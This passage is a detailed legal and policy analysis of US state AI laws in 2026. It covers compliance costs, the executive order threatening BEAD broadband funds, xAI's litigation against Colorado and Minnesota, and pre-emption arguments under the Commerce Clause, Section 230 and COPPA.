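| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | None estimated |
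| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million |

Only about a quarter of the $3.4 billion first-year total was for the rules on automated decisions, so quoting the whole amount as the cost of regulating AI would be misleading. The article also criticises the economists for averaging low, medium and high scenarios for business compliance, when a separate estimate of the upper bound would have been more useful. California narrowed the rules before adopting them in 2025, so the final cost is probably lower.

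Business groups more often cite Colorado. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points to a study by the Common Sense Institute, a pro-free-enterprise think tank unrelated to Common Sense Media. The study projected that the state's 2024 law on AI discrimination would leave Colorado with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in economic output. Colorado has since weakened the law.

ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group for software developers, argues that state laws could be prohibitively expensive for small businesses. It cites a finding that compliance makes up 17.22% of the total cost of building a regulated AI system. That finding comes from a study funded by the European Union and doesn't measure what any American state law costs. A representative of the group conceded to S&P Global that the full economic impact of the patchwork of state laws "remains uncertain".

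A more basic weakness of all three estimates is that they measure the cost of having rules, not the extra cost of having different rules in different states. In an invented example, a start-up spends $60,000 on age checks, reminders and a crisis protocol strict enough for every state, plus $5,000 on legal advice for each of twelve states, for a total of $120,000. One equally strict national law would cost it $65,000, so the patchwork accounts for $55,000. Replacing the twelve laws with a weak national law would save the start-up more, but much of the saving would come from having fewer protections to build. Research on actual costs would have to separate these two effects.

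### Which companies do the differences hurt?

Legal advice costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand users or a hundred million. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a commentary, argues that large firms can treat the differences between state laws as an ordinary business expense, but that for start-ups they are a barrier to entry. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from a group that lobbies for start-ups, objects less to any single rule than to the inconsistency between them, because a company with users in a dozen states can face a different set of obligations in each.

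That reasoning is sound, but it hardly applies to the frontier laws, whose revenue threshold exempts small developers from the heaviest duties. The three laws are also very similar. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as an apparently coordinated set that creates "a coherent compliance regime". Illinois's requirement of one audit a year is a substantial extra burden, but it doesn't conflict with the other two laws. Bills in other states have mostly followed the same model. CSIS includes proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

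The small chatbot company has a stronger complaint. California temporarily exempts it from audits, but it still has to follow the rest of Adam's Law. It also has to check every state's definition of a companion chatbot to see whether its product counts as one, and a mistake could lead to private lawsuits in several states.

Analysts disagree about how much these laws will diverge. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) argues that states are moving towards a consensus without help from Congress. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, likewise call the laws "broadly similar". But Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), which follows about 126 chatbot bills from 37 states, describes the rules as increasingly fragmented. The first view is closer to the truth about the laws' purpose, since every state wants disclosure and a crisis protocol,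 and nearly all want extra protection for minors. The second view has more support on the details, which engineers have to build to.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said on December 1, 2026 that it expected more state AI legislation in 2027 and beyond (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). The association warns in its report that inconsistent definitions and enforcement can raise compliance costs. When the nine newer chatbot laws take effect in 2027, companies will have actual costs to report, and it should be possible to compare what a chatbot company spends on compliance in one state with what it spends in twelve.

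## Can the federal government withhold money from states that regulate AI?

Under the December 2025 order, states could lose broadband money, and possibly other grants, if they have AI laws that the Trump administration considers onerous. A year later, no state is known to have lost money this way, and there is no sign that the Commerce Department has published the list of laws that the main threat depends on. If the administration goes ahead, states will have a strong argument that Congress never allowed it, but they may struggle to get a court to rule on it.

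### What the order tells agencies to do

President Trump gave seven main instructions:

| Task | Who must do it | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to sue states over AI laws | Justice Department | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9 |
| List onerous state AI laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | No sign of publication |
| Make states with listed laws ineligible for some BEAD money | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | No AI condition announced |
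| Consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants | All agencies | None | No known loss of money |
| Consider a national reporting standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list | Clock not started |
| Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline |
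| Recommend a federal law that pre-empts state AI laws | White House advisers | None | Sent to Congress on March 20 |

The Commerce Department's list matters most, because the broadband condition and the FCC's task both depend on it. Trump did not define "onerous". According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the list must at least include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. SB 53 and the Illinois Act consist largely of disclosure duties, so an official who thought those duties violated the First Amendment could list both.

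The order names only one state law, Colorado's law against discrimination by AI. A leaked draft had also criticised SB 53, and Bullock thought the removal of that criticism made it "merely probable", instead of virtually certain, that the law would be listed. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought it unclear whether California's SB 243 would be on the list.

The order exempts child-safety laws only from the last task in the table, the recommendation to Congress. That recommendation must also spare state laws on data-centre infrastructure and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The child-safety exemption does not cover lawsuits or grants, so the Commerce Department could list Adam's Law without breaking the order. The White House has said it won't target laws that protect children, ABC News reported, but the order does not require this. Bullock doubts that a blanket exemption would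 suit the administration, since states could rewrite many of the laws it dislikes as child-safety laws.

The FCC and the FTC have little power to override state AI laws themselves. The FCC regulates telecommunications services, which don't include AI. Bullock points out that even Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of pre-emption, thinks the FCC is highly unlikely to succeed. The FTC's policy statement could not by itself displace a state law, and Bullock knows of no case in which the agency has used its ban on deceptive practices to override a state's civil-rights or consumer laws.

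### Why $21 billion of broadband money was left over

Congress created BEAD in 2021 to bring fast internet to homes and businesses without it. The program's formula divided the $42.45 billion among the states based mainly on how many of those places each state has. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, must approve a state's spending plan before the state can draw its share.

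If states didn't need all the money to build networks, the original rules let them spend the rest on related services such as digital literacy, telehealth, cybersecurity and worker training, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. Officials call this money "non-deployment funds".

In June 2025 the Trump administration made building broadband networks much cheaper. NTIA blamed the Biden administration's requirements for raising costs and complained that the programme had yet to "put a single shovel in the ground" (*BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice*, 2025). It dropped its preference for fibre-optic cable and told states to choose the cheapest adequate bids, including satellite and wireless services. It also cancelled the three final plans it had already approved and withdrew permission for spending on anything other than deployment. ACLP, a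 communications policy institute at New York Law School, found that states planned to use an average of 47.3% of their allocations for construction, which left about $21 billion (*The $21 Billion Question*).

A state could lose its part of this money in three steps:

1. The Commerce Department lists one of the state's AI laws as onerous.
2. NTIA issues a notice that makes states with listed laws ineligible for non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allows.
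3. The state asks for its leftover money, and NTIA refuses.

The state would keep the money it had already won for building networks. The order doesn't explain how the state could become eligible again, though repealing the law would presumably be enough.

### How much California and Illinois could lose

| | Total allocation | Approved for construction | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1,864 million | $1,415 million | $449 million |
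| Illinois | $1,040 million | $831 million | About $209 million |

California's figures come from NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026). Illinois's allocation comes from NTIA's *State Allocation Totals*, and its construction cost comes from Fierce Network's *NTIA signs off on Illinois BEAD final proposal*. Fierce Network gives the remainder as about $169 million, apparently because it rounded the allocation down to $1 billion before subtracting.

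These are single payments, worth roughly $11 for each Californian and $16 for each person in Illinois. Some smaller states have much more to lose. *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) estimates West Virginia's non-deployment money at 2.8% of the state's $20.4 billion budget. That is about $570 million, which is more than California's total and over $300 per resident. The threat is therefore weakest against the states that have gone furthest in regulating AI. Bullock quotes two conservative writers, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who similarly argued about an earlier attempt in Congress to use BEAD money that rich progressive states can do without it but small rural states cannot.

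The pool of non-deployment funds is also shrinking. On September 3, 2026, NTIA announced that it would spend some of this money on homes and businesses that the first round had missed. Michael Santorelli, ACLP's director, estimated the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). That would leave $11.7 billion to $15.4 billion. The order tells NTIA to withhold only non-deployment funds from states with listed laws, so those states could probably still get their share of the new construction money.

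### Does the broadband statute allow an AI condition?

The order cites two provisions to support the administration's reading of the BEAD statute, which it has not yet had to defend in court. One lets NTIA approve a state's proposed use of funds only if it is in the public interest and serves the purposes of the Act. The other lists what the money can buy, ending with anything NTIA considers necessary for the programme's goals. The administration seems to reason that AI applications increase demand for fast internet, so state laws that hold back AI make the new networks less valuable. On this view, NTIA may consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether funding that state's plan is in the public interest.

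McGrail thinks this stretches the statute much too far. NTIA has to judge the spending a state proposes, and a plan to teach pensioners to use email is no worse because the state also requires AI companies to publish safety frameworks. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and here those items include laying cable, mapping coverage and connecting blocks of flats. McGrail also objects that the administration's reasoning has no obvious limit. Cryptocurrency needs the internet too, so NTIA could refuse money to states with strict cryptocurrency laws.

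The formula Congress set for dividing the money is another problem for the administration. It fixes each state's share, and NTIA must use it to redistribute unused money. The formula would mean little if NTIA could cut off a state because it disliked the state's other laws. This argument assumes that states still have a claim to their original shares. NTIA treats the $21 billion as savings, and McGrail leaves aside whether NTIA had the power to restructure the programme this way.

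Even if the statute is ambiguous, the states would probably have the better case. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of vast economic and political significance. The Court has mostly applied this doctrine to regulations, not grants, so applying it here would extend it slightly. The Court is also reluctant to read statutes as displacing the states' traditional powers, which helps the states because the BEAD statute never mentions AI.

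McGrail isn't neutral, since he works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and advised a senior Commerce official under President Biden. But Bullock also found it hard to take seriously the claim that AI transparency laws are connected to building broadband networks.

### The constitutional limits on grant conditions

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court required such conditions to serve the general welfare and not violate another part of the Constitution, which an AI condition could probably do. It would be harder to meet the Court's other requirements, that a condition be clear, be related to the purpose of the money, and not coerce states.

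The clear-notice test requires that a state be able to tell from the statute, or from rules the statute clearly authorises, what it is agreeing to. An official who read the BEAD statute in 2021 would have learned that the state needed a plan for unserved homes, but would have found nothing to suggest that a law on chatbots could cost the state money. NTIA could reply that states would see its notice before they accepted the leftover funds. But that notice would count only if Congress had clearly let NTIA impose an AI condition, so this test largely repeats the dispute over what the statute allows.

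**Relation to the grant's purpose.** In *Dole*, the Court accepted that a drinking age was related to safe highways. AI and broadband are related in that people use AI over the internet, and Arielle Roth, who runs NTIA, has called the relationship "symbiotic". But the order concerns state laws on AI, and it is hard to see how an audit of OpenAI's safety procedures would affect a company laying cable in rural Illinois. McGrail thinks this test is a closer call than the others, and expects a judge who accepts the administration's theory of the statute to accept it here too.

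Congress may use money to encourage states to adopt a policy, but it may not coerce them. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress had gone too far by threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, over 10% of a typical state's budget, if they refused to expand the programme. Bullock thought the BEAD condition was arguably coercive too. By McGrail's figures, however, even the most exposed states would lose only about 2% to 3% of a year's spending, and only once, while California would lose well under 1%. That makes the coercion argument hard to sustain.

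The states' best argument is therefore that Congress never gave NTIA this power. If Congress passed a statute that explicitly set the same condition, most of that argument would disappear.

### Would a court hear the case?

A similar challenge succeeded in November 2025, when a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Department of Transportation could not make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. The court held that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions.

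States would find it harder to sue over BEAD. Congress exempted NTIA's decisions about the programme from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. It also sent challenges to a single federal court in Washington, D.C. That court must uphold NTIA's decisions unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct, which does not obviously include an honest mistake about the law.

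The states could argue that a decision outside NTIA's powers isn't a decision under the statute, so these limits don't apply. The Supreme Court recently described this exception as narrow. Courts are more likely to hear constitutional claims, because they are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred such claims. The constitutional tests could therefore matter more than they otherwise would, even though the statutory argument is stronger.

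Bullock warns that the prospect of waiting years for the money could discourage a state from passing an AI law, even if the state would eventually win its lawsuit.

### The threat to other grants

The order's other funding clause could involve far more money than the one-time $21 billion left over from BEAD. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, at least $250 billion of it through discretionary grants, where an agency has some choice over who gets what.

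Trump told agencies to consider two conditions for these grants. An agency could refuse a grant to a state whose AI law conflicts with the order's policy, or it could require the state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasts. If California signed such an agreement for a three-year grant in January 2027, SB 53 would remain law, but the attorney general could not enforce it until 2030. Agencies can set these conditions without waiting for the Commerce Department's list, because the clause covers any conflicting law.

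Whether an agency can legally deny a state money over its AI laws depends on the grant. Some statutes let an agency refuse money for almost any reason, and a few grants may have a real connection to technology policy. Bullock expects that agencies could not legally impose this condition on most grants, because Congress never contemplated using them against AI laws. States could also challenge many such conditions under the Administrative Procedure Act, though not those on BEAD grants. If agencies attached the condition to many large grants at once, states would have a much stronger argument that it was coercive.

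### What has happened since the order

NTIA postponed its guidance on March 6, 2026, five days before it was due. Roth said the agency needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). The Commerce Department's list and the FTC's statement missed the same deadline. In late April the FTC promised its statement "very soon", and a White House official promised more progress in the following months, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

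At a House hearing on June 30, Roth said her agency had made "no final decision" on linking the money to AI laws. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who supports a bill to repeal the order, told her that Congress had not made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI. California and Illinois were then the only states whose construction plans NTIA had not approved. Another California Democrat, Nanette Barragán, suspected that politics was the reason. Roth denied treating California differently, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

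NTIA had approved both states' plans by the end of August. It approved Illinois's about seven weeks after Governor Pritzker signed the country's strictest frontier-model law. The approvals are some evidence that the agency wasn't using the construction money to punish the two states over AI.

The September notice dealt only with construction and left other uses of the funds for later guidance. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still waiting for that guidance at the end of September. NTIA wants to know the cost of the new construction round before issuing it. Drawing up the list of locations can take 97 days, bidding another 90 and federal review 90 more, so the guidance may not come before June 2027.

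This delay hurts states without AI laws as much as those with them, and the longer the administration holds the money as a threat, the more it annoys its own allies. Republican senators from Nebraska, Kansas and Maine have pressed NTIA to release money for more construction, and Deb Fischer of Nebraska also wants some for farm technology (Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026)).

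### California's dispute over net neutrality

A separate BEAD condition shows more clearly how such a threat works in practice. In November 2025 NTIA added Condition 50 to its grants. A state that takes the money must stop enforcing its laws on internet prices and net neutrality against any provider that receives BEAD funds. Net neutrality is the principle that providers treat all websites and apps equally. The ban on enforcement lasts 14 years and includes laws the state has not yet passed, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026).

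California has the country's strongest net neutrality law. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, estimated that complying with the grant's condition could cost Californians up to $16 billion by 2040, more than eleven times the $1.4 billion grant. In early November 2026 the state accepted the money but disputed the condition and said it would stand behind its law, according to *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026). Two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state's objection had not changed the agency's position.

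California was the last state to accept the money on NTIA's terms. This suggests states will accept an unwelcome condition when the grant is large and they need it. But Condition 50 concerns the internet service that the grant pays for, so it is easier to defend than a condition about AI. California also had $1.4 billion at stake in November, about three times what it could lose over its AI laws.

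### Have states backed down?

No state has clearly changed an AI bill because it feared losing federal money. The number of state AI bills rose after the order, and Illinois's legislature passed its frontier law while the state's broadband plan was still waiting for federal approval. Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor in the Senate, dismissed the threat and told the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent". Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law ten days after the federal government sent California formal notice of its broadband grant.

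Colorado weakened the one law that Trump's order names, but the state had its own reasons to do so. Governor Jared Polis already disliked the law before the order, and had supported broad federal pre-emption to get rid of it.

Direct political pressure may have had more effect than the funding threat. Axios reported in April that the White House had been calling legislators in Republican-led states to get AI bills changed. The effect of the funding threat is hard to isolate because a legislator who takes such a call may be thinking about the president's support as well as broadband money. Counts of bills also miss any that legislators decided not to introduce because of the threat. Such decisions are most likely to have happened in small rural states, where the money matters most.

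## Can the courts strike down state AI laws under existing federal law?

A court can strike down a state AI law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with a valid federal statute or regulation. Existing federal law gives judges little reason to strike down the frontier-model laws, and the chatbot laws are vulnerable mainly on free-speech grounds. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act. The federal government is known to have become a party to only one case against a state AI law, in Colorado, and the state replaced that law before any judge ruled on it.

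### What Colorado's 2024 law required

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. Developers of these systems, and the businesses that used them, had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic.

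The word "impact" was the main problem. Suppose a bank's AI system approved 60% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants without using data on their race. If that gap was foreseeable and unlawful, the bank had to take reasonable care to prevent it, even if the bank didn't intend to discriminate.

Developers also had to tell their customers, the public and the attorney general how they assessed and reduced such risks. Businesses using the systems had to adopt a risk-management policy and assess each system's impact every year, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The law exempted AI that businesses used to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

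### What xAI and the Justice Department claim

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, over the state's AI law, which was due to take effect on June 30.

xAI's main claim is about free speech. It argued that it would have to retrain Grok, add guardrails or reweight its training data until the answers matched Colorado's idea of fairness, and that a state may not compel a company to change its speech in this way. It also accused Colorado of favouring one viewpoint, because the law targeted some disparities but exempted efforts to promote diversity, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. The argument fits Grok's answer to a political question better than it fits a credit score, and the law was mostly about things like credit scores.

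The company made three other arguments:

- The law burdened interstate trade, because it applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it.
- Terms such as "reasonable care" and "algorithmic discrimination" were too vague to tell a developer what to do.
- The exemption for diversity treated people differently by race and sex without a good enough reason, which violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment.

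The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 and relied only on the Equal Protection Clause. It argued that Colorado was compelling companies to discriminate. If a university with 100 places adjusts its software to admit five more women, it admits five fewer men. The department said that liability based on "statistics alone" would push companies to make such adjustments. It also argued that the diversity exemption authorised deliberate discrimination.

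Colorado had a reasonable answer to the first argument. The law covered only "unlawful" disparities and required only reasonable care, so a statistical disparity alone did not violate it. A broad ruling for the department would also cast doubt on Congress's own ban on some employment practices with unjustified disparate effects. But the Supreme Court warned in 2015 that liability based on a statistical disparity alone might raise serious constitutional questions, so the department's theory can't be dismissed. The exemption was probably harder for Colorado to defend. Advertising a job more widely excludes nobody, but a company might have read the exemption as permission to go further.

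The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies to be of general public importance. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the Justice Department join xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act on the day it asked, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The provision's limit to equal protection cases may partly explain why the department made no argument about interstate trade, although President Trump had told it to use that argument in his December 2025 order. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) noticed the omission in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

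The department's complaint cites Trump's order as a statement of policy. But both complaints base their legal claims on the Constitution, so revoking the order would not change those claims.

### The agreement not to enforce the law

Weiser did not oppose the department's entry, and the same day he joined xAI and the department in asking the court to pause the case. xAI's complaint had quoted concerns about the law from Governor Polis and five other leading Colorado Democrats, including Weiser, according to News From The States' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*.

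Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on April 27. His order is based on the parties' agreement and the cost of litigation, and doesn't address whether the law is constitutional. It bars the attorney general from starting an investigation or enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order protects every company the law covered, not just xAI. It also applies to any replacement that legislators passed in the same session.

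### How the legislature changed the law

In May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Until then, legislators had agreed only to postpone the old law. xAI's suit may have helped end the deadlock, but state politicians had wanted changes for two years.

| | 2024 law | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
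| Diversity exemption | Yes | None |
| Developers' disclosures | To customers, the public and the attorney general | To customers |
| Risk policy and yearly impact assessment | Required of businesses that use AI | Not required |

The new law, which applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, mainly requires notice and a chance to correct errors. If a landlord's software helps to reject a tenant, for example, the landlord must have disclosed that it uses such software and must explain the software's role within 30 days of the decision. The tenant can then correct wrong data and, to the extent commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a person who can overturn the decision.

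Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before they can be sued. But the law does not exempt small businesses, and IAPP notes that it also covers non-profits.

Both of the Justice Department's arguments concern provisions that Colorado's replacement law leaves out. A federal proposal in July 2026 still named the old law as a target, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

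xAI may have trouble showing that the new law affects Grok at all. A chatbot that answers questions is outside the law if nobody intends or markets it for important decisions about people, and if its terms of use prohibit using its output for them. xAI could probably meet those conditions by drafting its terms carefully, unless it wants to sell Grok to banks and employers.

### Where the Colorado case stands

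By mid-November 2026 the court had not ruled on any of the constitutional claims. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to request an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. The rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) expected the final version shortly before January 1.

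If Colorado adopted the rules on December 18, xAI would have to file by January 15. If the court ruled on May 3, the attorney general could act only on violations that occurred after May 17, more than four months after the law took effect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw's employer, has asked for a twelve-month grace period, and the court's order may give companies part of that time.

Weiser won't be in office to defend the new law for long. Voters chose Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, to succeed him, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*.

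### Does California regulate the whole country?

xAI's argument about interstate trade matters more for the frontier laws, because a duty imposed by one state can change how a developer behaves everywhere. Critics say this violates the dormant Commerce Clause. The Supreme Court made that argument much harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but produce almost none of it, so farmers in other states bore nearly all the cost. They argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule. The Court's main concern in such cases is protectionism, and California's ban applied equally to its own few pig farmers.

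The frontier laws don't favour local companies either. Illinois may have few or no large frontier developers, but California had hardly any pig farmers when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to its pork law. SB 53 falls most heavily on California's own industry, since several of the leading laboratories are based there.

The farmers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the source of the test for clearly excessive burdens on interstate trade. They lost on this point too, but four justices would have let the claim go ahead, and six accepted that judges may sometimes weigh burdens against benefits. A company can therefore still use *Pike* against a state AI law.

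Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, argues that state proposals like the RAISE Act are unlikely to make anyone much safer, so even a moderate burden on interstate commerce is excessive. Bullock replies that this is a disagreement about policy, which judges usually leave to legislators. He also points out that the law struck down in *Pike* protected the reputation of Arizona's cantaloupe growers, and that the Court distinguished it from safety laws, where states have more freedom.

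The small size of the burden is another problem for challengers. The pork producers estimated that California's rule would raise their production costs by 9.2%, and still lost. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue spent $20 million a year on frameworks, reports and audits, that would be 0.1% of its revenue.

A challenge would be stronger if state laws contradicted one another. In 1959, the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on lorries, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and drivers would have had to change them on the way. The frontier AI laws do not contradict one another in this way, and a chatbot company can vary its settings by state much more easily than a driver can change mudguards.

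The frontier laws' rules on internal use are probably the most vulnerable to a court challenge. The California pork rule at issue in *Ross* applies only to pork that enters the state. But a developer might train a model in Texas, let only its Texas staff use it, and still have to send California a summary of the risks. In *Ross*, the Court left open a challenge to laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. California could respond that the developer does business there and that a model that escaped in Texas could harm Californians within minutes. That argument seems strong if the developer has offices or customers in California, but much weaker if it has neither.

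### Can a state make developers publish their risk assessments?

The Justice Department's equal protection theory doesn't help challengers of the frontier or chatbot laws, which don't sort people by race or sex or require equal results between groups. It is a bigger threat to state rules on AI in hiring. xAI's compelled-speech theory is more relevant, because SB 53 and the laws modeled on it require companies to publish a great deal of information.

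In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle content such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the reports made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. A frontier developer could similarly argue that catastrophic risk from AI is speculative and that the state is making it write as if the risk were established.

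That argument is weaker than it looks, because a developer chooses its own safety rules and can say in its framework that it considers a risk remote. Much of what else it must disclose is factual, such as which tests it ran and who ran them. Public companies already have to describe risks to investors, and courts generally allow that requirement. The summaries of catastrophic risk are the most open to challenge, since they require judgment.

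Another xAI suit may test part of this. In December 2025 the company sued over AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish information about their training data. A trial judge refused to block the law, and an appeal was pending in late April 2026, according to Cooper and colleagues.

### Does Section 230 protect chatbot companies?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts something libelous on a forum, the victim can sue the user but usually not the forum. Section 230 also overrides state laws that are inconsistent with it.

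Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's content. A company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content gets no protection. When a chatbot tells a child that it loves her, the company that trained and runs the model seems at least partly responsible for creating those words, since no other user wrote them. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it doesn't cover AI-generated text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the Court has never decided the question.

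Companies have a better argument for Section 230 protection when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, because it is passing on somebody else's information. They also have a better argument when a user wrote the description that makes a customised character cruel or flirtatious, though the model still writes each reply. Even if a court accepted those arguments, Section 230 would not obviously override rules on time limits, parental controls or crisis protocols, because a company can follow them without being treated as a publisher.

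Section 230 is less likely to pre-empt the frontier laws, because they regulate a developer's own tests, statements and security, and do not make the developer liable for what its users write.

### Does federal children's privacy law override the chatbot rules?

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 federal law, regulates the collection of personal information from children under 13. An online service that is directed at these children, or knows it is collecting a child's data, must generally notify a parent and get consent first. COPPA bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with how it treats the activities it covers.

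Most of Adam's Law does not concern those activities. COPPA does not regulate simulated romance, flattery or session lengths, and it does not protect users aged 13 to 17, who probably make up most of the minors on these services. In *Jones v. Google* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers California also held that COPPA allows state claims against conduct that COPPA itself forbids. The court read "inconsistent" to mean contradictory, so state law can supplement the federal rules.

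The ban on selling children's data is a closer question. COPPA lets a company share a 12-year-old's information with third parties if a parent agrees, but Adam's Law forbids the company to sell it at all. A company could argue that California is banning what Congress allowed. California could reply that the company can obey both laws by not selling the data, and that COPPA does not give anyone a right to sell it. California seems more likely to win.

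There may be one real contradiction between Adam's Law and COPPA. COPPA lets a parent forbid a company from keeping a young child's information in retrievable form. But if a child seriously self-harms because of conversations with a chatbot, Adam's Law requires the company to keep the relevant records for at least three years. If the parent of an 11-year-old demanded deletion during that time, the company might be unable to obey both laws. A court would probably set aside the retention rule only in such cases and leave the rest of Adam's Law intact.

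### Why can't a federal agency simply override the states?

Trump's order asks the FCC and the FTC to look for ways to override state AI laws. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency can't pre-empt state law unless Congress has given it power to act. A judge would therefore first ask whether a statute lets the agency regulate AI safety or chatbots, and then whether the agency's rule conflicts with the state's law.

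The dispute over net neutrality shows how an agency can fail to pre-empt state law because it lacks authority over the subject. In 2017 the FCC reclassified broadband as a service over which it had little power, repealed its net neutrality rules and tried to stop states from writing their own. A federal appeals court struck down the blanket ban on state rules in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). It reasoned that the FCC could not give up its authority over a subject and also forbid states to regulate it, and California's net neutrality law survived.

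AI isn't a communications service. Also, since 2024 judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so the FCC couldn't rely much on vague wording.

The FTC has power over deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies. The administration argues that a state law is pre-empted if it forces a model to give untrue answers, since those answers would deceive consumers. Even if a court accepted this argument, it would hardly affect the laws in California and Illinois, because they require true statements, such as a notice that a chatbot is a machine or an honest report on a frontier model's safety tests.

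No existing federal regulation clearly conflicts with the main state AI laws either. Bullock points out that a company facing high costs from a law that was already pre-empted could have sued without waiting for the Justice Department. As of December 2025, he knew of no such suit against the best-known state AI laws.

### Why has nobody challenged the frontier laws?

The most likely plaintiffs have little reason to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois Act, the strictest of the three, and complying costs a large laboratory little compared with its revenue. A developer that sued to keep its safety policies private would also attract bad publicity.

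xAI is more willing to fight than its competitors, but its suit against Minnesota shows the risk of waiting. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic image of the person undressed, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. The Justice Department supported it with a statement of interest, a filing that gives the government's views without making it a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

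The judge refused to block the ban on September 4. He did not consider whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech claim. His main reason, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, was that the company had waited about three months after the law passed, which suggested that the harm was not urgent. xAI has appealed.

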